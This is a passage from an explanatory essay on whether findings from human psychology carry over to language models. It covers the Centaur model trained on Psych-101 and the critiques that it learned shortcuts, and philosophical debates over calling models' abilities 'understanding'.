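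A more serious difference is that a model's scores depend heavily on its instructions. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that the same model can show different traits when the topic or the system instructions change. In *MindShift*, prompts that pushed large models strongly towards or away from a trait moved their scores in the expected direction 95% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the scales track the trait described in the prompt. But psychologists value a personality score because it helps predict how a person will behave next year and in other company. A model playing an anxious character may answer every question about anxiety consistently, then answer quite differently under a different prompt. Its score is at best a guide to how it will behave under the same instructions.

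### Centaur

If human and AI minds share kinds of cognition, an AI model might also help to predict people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on human choices. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, written out as text. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to improve Centaur's predictions of what each participant did next.

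The researchers set aside 10% of the participants for testing. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. A perfect predictor scores 0, and someone guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

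| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The two-step task was the familiar task with a new story. In the standard version, a player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien there who may hand over treasure. Some people repeat the choices that led to treasure last time, while others consider which planet each rocket usually flies to. The new version, which Centaur had not trained on, replaced the rockets with magic carpets. When Centaur played the two-step task by itself, its simulated players used both strategies and mixtures of them, as people do.

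In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and artificial agents' moves with 35%. Human participants had also predicted human moves more accurately than artificial ones. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur predicted behaviour with up to 64% accuracy across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from this study alone.

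*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of human participants. AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments on simulated participants, and the researchers then tested these theories in ten experiments with real people. They report that theories developed this way can generalise to people.

### Does Centaur take a shortcut?

People's choices in a long experiment tend to follow patterns, such as sticking with one button, so a model could predict many of them without using information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it couldn't see earlier choices.

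In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When the prompt contained only the participant's earlier choices, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur beat those models on all four. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

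The test with the false instruction is weaker than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, not to follow the prompt. If a transcript shows someone who was told to press J but keeps pressing other keys, a good model should predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the full original text than with any altered version. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the critics had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme.

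Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt step by step. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − error with the altered prompt) / (ln *k* − error with the full prompt)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the error from random guessing. Across 27 experiments, *R* fell from 1 to 0.84 when the researchers removed the instructions, and to −0.12 when they also replaced what participants saw, and the results they got, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". With only the earlier choices left, *R* was −0.26, which is worse than guessing.

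So the models did use what the participants saw and were told, although instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found. The shortcut Xie and Zhu described works on the two step-by-step tasks they examined, but not on most of the others. The drop below chance probably exaggerates the effect, since the models had never been trained on text with such vague phrases.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects, each trial was independent, and shuffling hardly changed the model's predictions. In an experiment on choosing between money now and more money later, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling changed them a lot. A model that had learned only a general tendency to continue sequences probably wouldn't show this difference.

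Oh and Gobet's results also show limits to Centaur's success. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match their copy of Centaur on new participants, so predicting behaviour in familiar experiments doesn't seem to take a very sophisticated model. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had no training on human choices, and larger models did better. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in familiar experiments is predictable, so that psychologists can see where their theories could improve.

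### Copying a pattern without what produces it

Even if Centaur predicted people's choices perfectly, we would not know how it did so. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is to explain a machine's performance by the theory that explains people's because the two perform alike. They gave five general language models a description of the two-step task and found that the models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, without training on human data. They treat the comparison as only descriptive, because Centaur's figures come straight from the network and the other models' figures are estimated from repeated answers. Another possible explanation for the result is that the task has only a few sensible strategies, so people and competent machines often make the same choices, which is the convergence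 Block described.

Da Pelo and colleagues also argue that Centaur lacks a mechanism the task requires, because its weights don't change after each reward. This seems too strict, since a model could keep a running estimate of each option's value in its internal activity as the transcript grows. Oh and Gobet's models did very badly without the feedback, which suggests that something like this may happen. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that the same method could fit any behaviour with some statistical regularity, human or not, and so leads to a model of behaviour without cognition.

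These objections apply less to ordinary language models, which weren't trained on the results of particular experiments. But they learned from human text, so they too can match a human pattern just by having read about it. Suppose a model prefers a sure gain to a slightly better gamble, as people often do. The strength of this match as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the model weighed risks as we do than if it had only read about the pattern. If the match had a probability of 0.9 given a shared process and 0.8 from reading alone, seeing it would multiply the odds of a shared process by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the probability from reading alone were 0.2, it would multiply the odds by 4.5.

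The confound weakens the evidence for a shared process but isn't evidence against one. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that people had aims when they wrote the training text, so a model that learned to represent those aims could predict the text better. Training on human text might then produce something like the human process, as well as copies of its results. They also note that, on some theories, the brain has an objective much like a language model's, which is to predict what comes next. If that objective ruled out cognition, those theories would imply that humans lack cognition too.

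Hussain and colleagues argue mostly against people who dismiss models as "just" predictors or "just" machines. They also ask anyone who dismisses a model's success as memorisation to show that the model did memorise it, and to explain why that counts against cognition, since people also rely on memory in reasoning tests. This is a fair demand, but anyone who claims that a model shares a human bias should likewise show that the model didn't simply read about it. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they make no positive case for model cognition.

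Testing models in new situations can help show whether they match people because they share a process or only because they read similar material in training, but few researchers have tried it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. The logical reasoning task used to test Centaur was not in Psych-101, but its questions were based on a law school admission test, and Llama may well have read similar questions in its original training. Giving an old task a new story is also a fairly mild test, because the task's structure stays the same.

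Researchers can also intervene by changing something that should affect the process but would not affect a copied answer. Oh and Gobet's shuffling changed the prompt in this way. It showed that their models were sensitive to how each experiment works, but not that the models get from the evidence to a choice as people do.

### Errors that people make and models don't

People's mistakes are especially informative when they come from limits that a model doesn't have. In University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues report that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a news report in *Science* (2025), critics found that it recalled too many digits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues never ran severe tests of this sort on Centaur, and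 that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment.

There is more evidence from reading. People spend longer on a word they didn't expect, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how early studies found that the better a model predicted the next word, the better it explained reading times. Studies from about 2022 onwards found that better predictors explained reading times worse, because the models had become much better at prediction than readers. For example, a model expects "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where Presley was born. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion.

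Memory within a text also differs. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, but language models predict only mild difficulty there. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take "table" as the subject, and models make this mistake much less often. Oh and Linzen infer that words interfere with each other less in models than in people. Wang and Sun did find strong interference in models when a stream of text kept changing the same value, but that task is very different. A verb has only a few candidate subjects, and grammar helps to choose between them, while the stream gave the models hundreds of equally suitable values. So we can expect a finding about interference in human memory to hold for models only with particular kinds of material.

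When researchers reduced the influence of very common words, which people are unlikely to keep in memory, a language model's predictions about deeply nested sentences became more like people's. Models trained on less text also matched reading times better. This is close to Rupert's proposed test of whether a model of one case fits another after a few adjustments, and here the adjustment has a clear psychological meaning.

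*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested many models on Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. It found that post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant, consistently made models match human behaviour less well, whatever their size, family or purpose. The models most people use are therefore a worse match for human psychology than the base models they came from. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models could perform well on psychologists' decision tasks without learning as people do.

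### Which findings carry over

Suppose psychologists discover that people remember a phone number better after hearing someone sing it. We would have little reason to expect this in a language model, because the effect presumably depends on the limits of human memory, and a model can read the number back from its context window. Now suppose they discover that people rate an argument as stronger when it opens with a personal story. We should expect a base model to reproduce this effect at least roughly, because it learned from text by people who were persuaded this way. A model trained as an assistant might show it less. To find out whether the effect has the same cause in the model, researchers would have to test kinds of story and argument that its training text didn't cover, and check whether the effect gets stronger and weaker under the same conditions as in people.

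Human findings that depend on what words mean or what a task demands have predicted AI behaviour best so far. One example is the MMPI's check for inconsistent answers. Findings about human limits carry over only where the model has a similar limit, and personality scores carry over only while the model's instructions stay the same. Predictions that a model with one ability will also have another have done badly, even when the questions are very similar. Models like Centaur are useful for predicting human behaviour in experiments similar to those they were trained on, but are much less dependable in others.

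These conclusions may need checking again as models change. In 2020, better text predictors were also better models of human readers, but this was no longer true of the models released a few years later.

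## Keeping, splitting or dropping the word "understanding"

A teacher who says that a pupil understands a poem expects the pupil to be able, for example, to paraphrase it, spot a misquotation and answer a new question about it. When people say the same of a language model, some of these expectations are met and others aren't. Scientists could keep a single broad category of understanding for people and machines, split it into several, or drop the word from their theories. They could agree about every experiment and still choose differently, because the choice is about how to classify the results.

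### One category, many ways of working

On the broad definition, a system understands a subject if it can use information about it flexibly, including in new situations, however it does so. We already use the word this way for people, since we say two pupils both understand fractions without asking what happens in their brains.

Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, argues that we can't observe other people's understanding, but we attribute it to them because this lets us predict what they will do while ignoring the complicated biology behind it. Van Dijk therefore wants to ask when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a model, given its behavior and its role in society, instead of whether the model has "real" understanding.

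Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also apply the word to models, though they say they are not functionalists. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands someone who asks for the capital of France, and take them literally. Loose talk usually has a more exact version. Someone who says a train left at three will admit, if challenged, that it left at 3.04. Cappelen and Dever say that "ChatGPT understood my question" has no more exact version, which is one of their reasons for thinking the remark isn't loose.

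Cappelen and Dever also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. One, the "just an X" fallacy, is to dismiss a model as *just* a text predictor, and it is close to the redescription fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This reply is too quick, because a sceptic could try to explain everything that makes us *say* that a model understands without admitting that it does, just as someone can explain every reported ghost sighting by draughts and tricks of the light without admitting that there are ghosts. But the explanation would have to be detailed, and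 Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody has one.

The performance–existence fallacy is to conclude from a system's mistakes that it has no mind. Small children sometimes refuse to answer a question because an imaginary friend told them not to, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. Pointing out the fallacy is a good reply to someone who denies that models have any mental life, but it does less to show that a model understands a particular subject. A pupil who clearly has a mind can still make mistakes that show they haven't understood a poem.

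Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the opposite direction from Cappelen and Dever. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model answers questions and answering takes intentions, so the model has intentions. Which argument to accept depends on whether we are more confident that the model answers questions or that it lacks intentions. Users' reports that "it answered me" don't help much, because users would probably say this of any system that wrote fluent and relevant replies, whether or not it had intentions.

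The main objection to a single broad category is that it may be too loose to predict anything, as Rupert argued about memory in general. Defenders of the category can answer with a test. Researchers could list twenty things that someone who understands a contract should be able to do, such as summarising it, finding a contradiction in it or working out who pays if a delivery is late. They could then test many people and many models on ten of these, chosen at random, and use the results to predict scores on the other ten. If the predictions are good for both groups, the broad category is useful, even if it doesn't predict reading times or forgetting. If they are good only for people, the category only seems to extend to models. The gap between models' ability to define a concept and their ability to use it is a reason to expect worse predictions for them, but nobody has run a test like this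 on a wide enough range of tasks to know.

### Several kinds of understanding

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer recommended that scientists study different modes of understanding. They cited a 2022 survey in which researchers who work on language split 51% to 49% over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that people understand things mainly through compact concepts and causal models, while language models rely on statistical patterns in more text than any person could read. They expected people to do better on problems with little recorded knowledge but strong causal mechanisms, and models to do better on problems that require a huge store of recorded knowledge. That prediction looks less secure now that models are so strong at mathematics, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, because scientists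 could still find out which modes exist and what each is good for.

Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul suggested a similar division of knowledge the same year. They granted that language models have "instrumental" knowledge, which a system gains by using next-word prediction as a tool, and asked how far this includes people's "worldly" knowledge, which rests on structured models of the world. On their account, worldly knowledge comes in degrees, and researchers could measure how much a language model has.

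*Six misconceptions about large language models* makes the practical case for separating functional from human-like understanding. Some academic publishers tell authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The paper objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, and recommends asking how reliably a given system does particular tasks. An editor could then learn that a model is good at finding errors in a proof but bad at judging whether a result is interesting, which is more useful than a general statement about thinking.

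The label "human-like" can exclude machines whatever they do, though, just as defining addition as something that brains do would. A better division would rest on a feature that people or machines might turn out to have. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's division between types of computation. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" relies on a link between those particular words. Inferring B from "if A then B" and "A" uses a procedure that works whatever A and B are about. People do both, and a language model might too. A system that uses the general procedure should do about as well with unfamiliar content as with familiar content.

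Opponents of splitting ask where it would stop. One reader follows a story by picturing the scenes and another by keeping track of who wants what. If every such difference made a new kind, there could be as many kinds of understanding as readers. Craver's extra condition for splitting a kind rules out many of these splits, but probably not all the unwanted ones, because any two readers differ a little in what they can do.

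Splitting also leaves fewer cases of each kind to learn from, which gives researchers a reason to stop. If they sort a hundred tested readers into ten kinds, they have on average only ten cases of each. A split is worth making when it improves predictions by more than the smaller samples worsen them. Suppose that 90% of pupils who can define a slant rhyme can also write one, compared with only 60% of models that can define one. Grouping them together would lead researchers to expect too little of the pupils and too much of the models, so a split would help. Separating picturers from trackers gains nothing if they answer the same questions equally well. By this standard, the line need not fall between people and machines, since some models might belong with some people.

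### "Quasi-understanding"

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Interpretivist philosophers think that to believe something is to behave in a way that others can appropriately interpret as believing it. Chalmers uses the same condition to define quasi-belief (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*), but doesn't claim that it is all there is to belief. People who disagree about whether models have beliefs can therefore agree that models have quasi-beliefs. By analogy, a system has quasi-understanding of a text if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as understanding the text.

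"Quasi-understanding" covers people as well as machines, because people also behave in ways that we can interpret as understanding. So "quasi-" doesn't mean "fake", and the term doesn't split understanding into a real kind and an imitation. It leaves open whether the word "understanding" should also cover both people and machines.

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat's shape. Congdon objects that by this standard even ELIZA, the 1960s imitation psychiatrist, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, although talking to a language model seems different in kind, not just better. Congdon thinks we must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Congdon also points out that a single prompt can make a model play a villain whose quasi-beliefs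 are the opposite of its earlier ones, and doubts that something so easily reversed is a psychological state.

The villain example counts less against quasi-understanding. A model playing a villain will say that it wants the hero to fail, but it still has to keep track of where the hero is and what the hero knows. Much of its ability to follow a story stays the same even when the role changes what it claims to believe.

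A more serious problem is that quasi-states are easy to have, because the definition depends only on behaviour. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, would have quasi-understanding for an hour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Chalmers, offers a stricter approach. It compares two versions of the old puzzle of how to work out what someone believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson's version allows only facts about the person's behaviour as evidence, while David Lewis's allows all the physical facts, which for Block's machine would include the table. Chalmers proposes to look inside AI systems for "generalized" attitudes, which resemble beliefs and desires but need not have every feature of the human ones.

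### Doing without the word

Philosophers have already proposed dropping other psychological terms from science. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" covers quite different kinds of states. Someone who jumps back from a snake has a fast, automatic reaction that other animals share, with a typical facial expression. Guilt can last for months and depends on what a person believes and plans. Griffiths compared "emotion" to "superlunary", the old word for everything beyond the orbit of the moon. Those things exist, but being beyond the moon explains nothing about them, so astronomers don't use the category.

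Edouard Machery made the same sort of argument about concepts in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists had long disagreed about what a concept is. Some thought a person's concept of a dog was a summary of what dogs are typically like, others a set of memories of particular dogs, and others a small theory explaining, for example, why dogs pant. Machery thought people have all three and use them in different ways, and that a discovery about one is a poor guide to the others. He recommended that psychologists talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories and stop using the word "concept", which had led them to argue about which account was correct.

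Splitters could accept everything in this argument except the last step, and keep "concept" as a general name for all three. Machery goes further because a shared name invites people to generalise from one to the others. The same might be true of "understanding". If a company says that its model understands insurance policies, customers will expect it to do whatever a person who understood them could do. A researcher who avoided the word might instead report that the model finds the relevant clause in policies of up to fifty pages, applies it correctly to invented claims, and misses half of the contradictions between clauses. Each of these statements could prove false, and none of them suggests the others.

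Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), shares the worry behind this policy. Words such as "knows" and "thinks" make models seem more human than they are, and we are more tempted to see them that way as they get better at imitating human language. But Shanahan's remedy is milder, which is to remind ourselves repeatedly how the systems actually work. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein mention a different reason for changing our vocabulary, though they don't pursue it. Language models may be so unlike the minds we know that there is no fact about whether our existing mental concepts apply to them, and the better question may be which concepts we should design. Goldstein and Levinstein instead test models against existing theories, and find strong evidence that models represent the world but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions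 to act that beliefs and desires require.

Dropping the word would cause difficulties outside the laboratory. A nurse who understood the warning on a drug label and ignored it is more to blame than one who misread it. A patient who asks whether a model understood a note about an allergy wants to know whether to trust its advice. Without the word, it may be hard to ask about blame and trust in such cases.

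An eliminativist can partly answer the question about trust, because we trust many things without thinking that they understand anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and compares learning from a chatbot with learning from a scientific instrument. A patient can trust a thermometer because someone has checked its readings. But a thermometer does only one thing, while patients ask chatbots questions that no tester thought of. When we say that a doctor understands allergies, we mean partly that the doctor will cope with an unusual case. An eliminativist would need another way to say this, perhaps by stating the range of cases in which a system has proved reliable, but a patient can't be expected to work through such a statement.

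The difficulty about responsibility is smaller than it looks, because a court can investigate blame without using the word "understand". It can ask whether the nurse had read the label, knew that the drug was dangerous and could have chosen another. If a company's model gave the advice, the court can ask what the company had tested and what it told customers to expect. Whether a model itself could ever be to blame is a much harder question, but it would be hard even if everyone agreed that the model understood the label.

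The case for dropping the word "understanding" is much stronger for research papers than for ordinary speech. Even in research, it holds only if the different abilities turn out to be as loosely related as fear and guilt. Psychologists still use both "emotion" and "concept", which suggests that such words are hard to give up, though it doesn't show that Griffiths and Machery were wrong.

### Banning the word for one conversation

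Boyle's advice to ban a disputed word and see what disagreement remains resembles a method that Chalmers set out in detail in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Chalmers begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, and doesn't if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means.

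To test whether a dispute is verbal, we forbid the word and look for another sentence that the two sides disagree about as part of the original dispute. Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the original one if agreeing on whether the new sentence is true would lead both sides to agree about the original sentence. If no such new sentence exists, the dispute is verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for words that express very basic ideas, because a language may have no other words for stating the disagreement.

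Suppose a tenant's lease allows one dog with the landlord's written consent, and the landlord has written, "Biscuit is welcome," about the tenant's dog. A language model is given both documents and outputs that the tenant may keep Biscuit but may not get a second dog. Marta says the model understands the lease, and Owen says it doesn't. Now suppose neither of them may use "understand" or near synonyms such as "grasp" and "comprehend".

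Owen says that the model has only matched the lease to others like it. Marta predicts that it would also answer correctly if the lease contained a rule that no real lease contains, such as one allowing dogs only in months whose names include the letter R. Owen predicts that it would fail. This is a real disagreement, and they can settle it by adding the rule to the lease and asking whether dogs may stay in July. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably pass.

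If the model passes and Owen changes his mind, the dispute was about generality. If he doesn't, we have to look for another source of the disagreement. He might say that nothing inside the model records whether the tenant has consent, which researchers could check by examining the network. Or he might say that the model has never seen a dog. Marta already knows that, so they would have to find a consequence they expect it to have. For example, if Owen expects the model to overlook that dogs bark at night, they can test that.

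Owen might finally argue that the model, unlike Marta, has no conscious experience of reading a lease. If Marta thinks it does, they have a real disagreement about consciousness, which no question about dogs will settle. Chalmers's test may also fail for a word as basic as "conscious", so being unable to restate the disagreement in other words would not prove that it was verbal. If Marta agrees with Owen about consciousness and everything else, they differ only over the word "understanding". Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Understanding₁ could be the general and flexible use of information, and understanding₂ the same with conscious experience. Marta and Owen can then agree that the model has the first and lacks the second.

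They might still want to know which of the two is *really* understanding. Chalmers thinks the answer matters only if they are interested in the English language. He recommends asking what we want understanding to do, such as support predictions or justify trust, and then finding out which states can do it. He expects that for most philosophical terms, several different states will each do part of what we want.

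Some philosophers think people are too quick to call a dispute merely verbal. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* therefore says that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal has a "heavy burden of proof". Chalmers's test fits this caution because it applies to particular people rather than to a question in general. Marta and Owen may have been arguing only about a word, while Cappelen and Dever have a real disagreement with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about whether models have intentions.

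The test also shows why a verbal question can still matter to other people. Chalmers grants that words matter where laws, contracts or strong associations depend on them, as with "murder" and "torture". Suppose Marta and Owen have to advise the tenant. If they say the model understands the lease, the tenant may also rely on it about subletting, which neither of them has tested. If they say it doesn't, the tenant may ignore its correct answer about the dog. They would do better to say which questions it has answered correctly, and to add that a psychologist comparing readers, or a lawyer deciding who is liable, might need to draw the line elsewhere.
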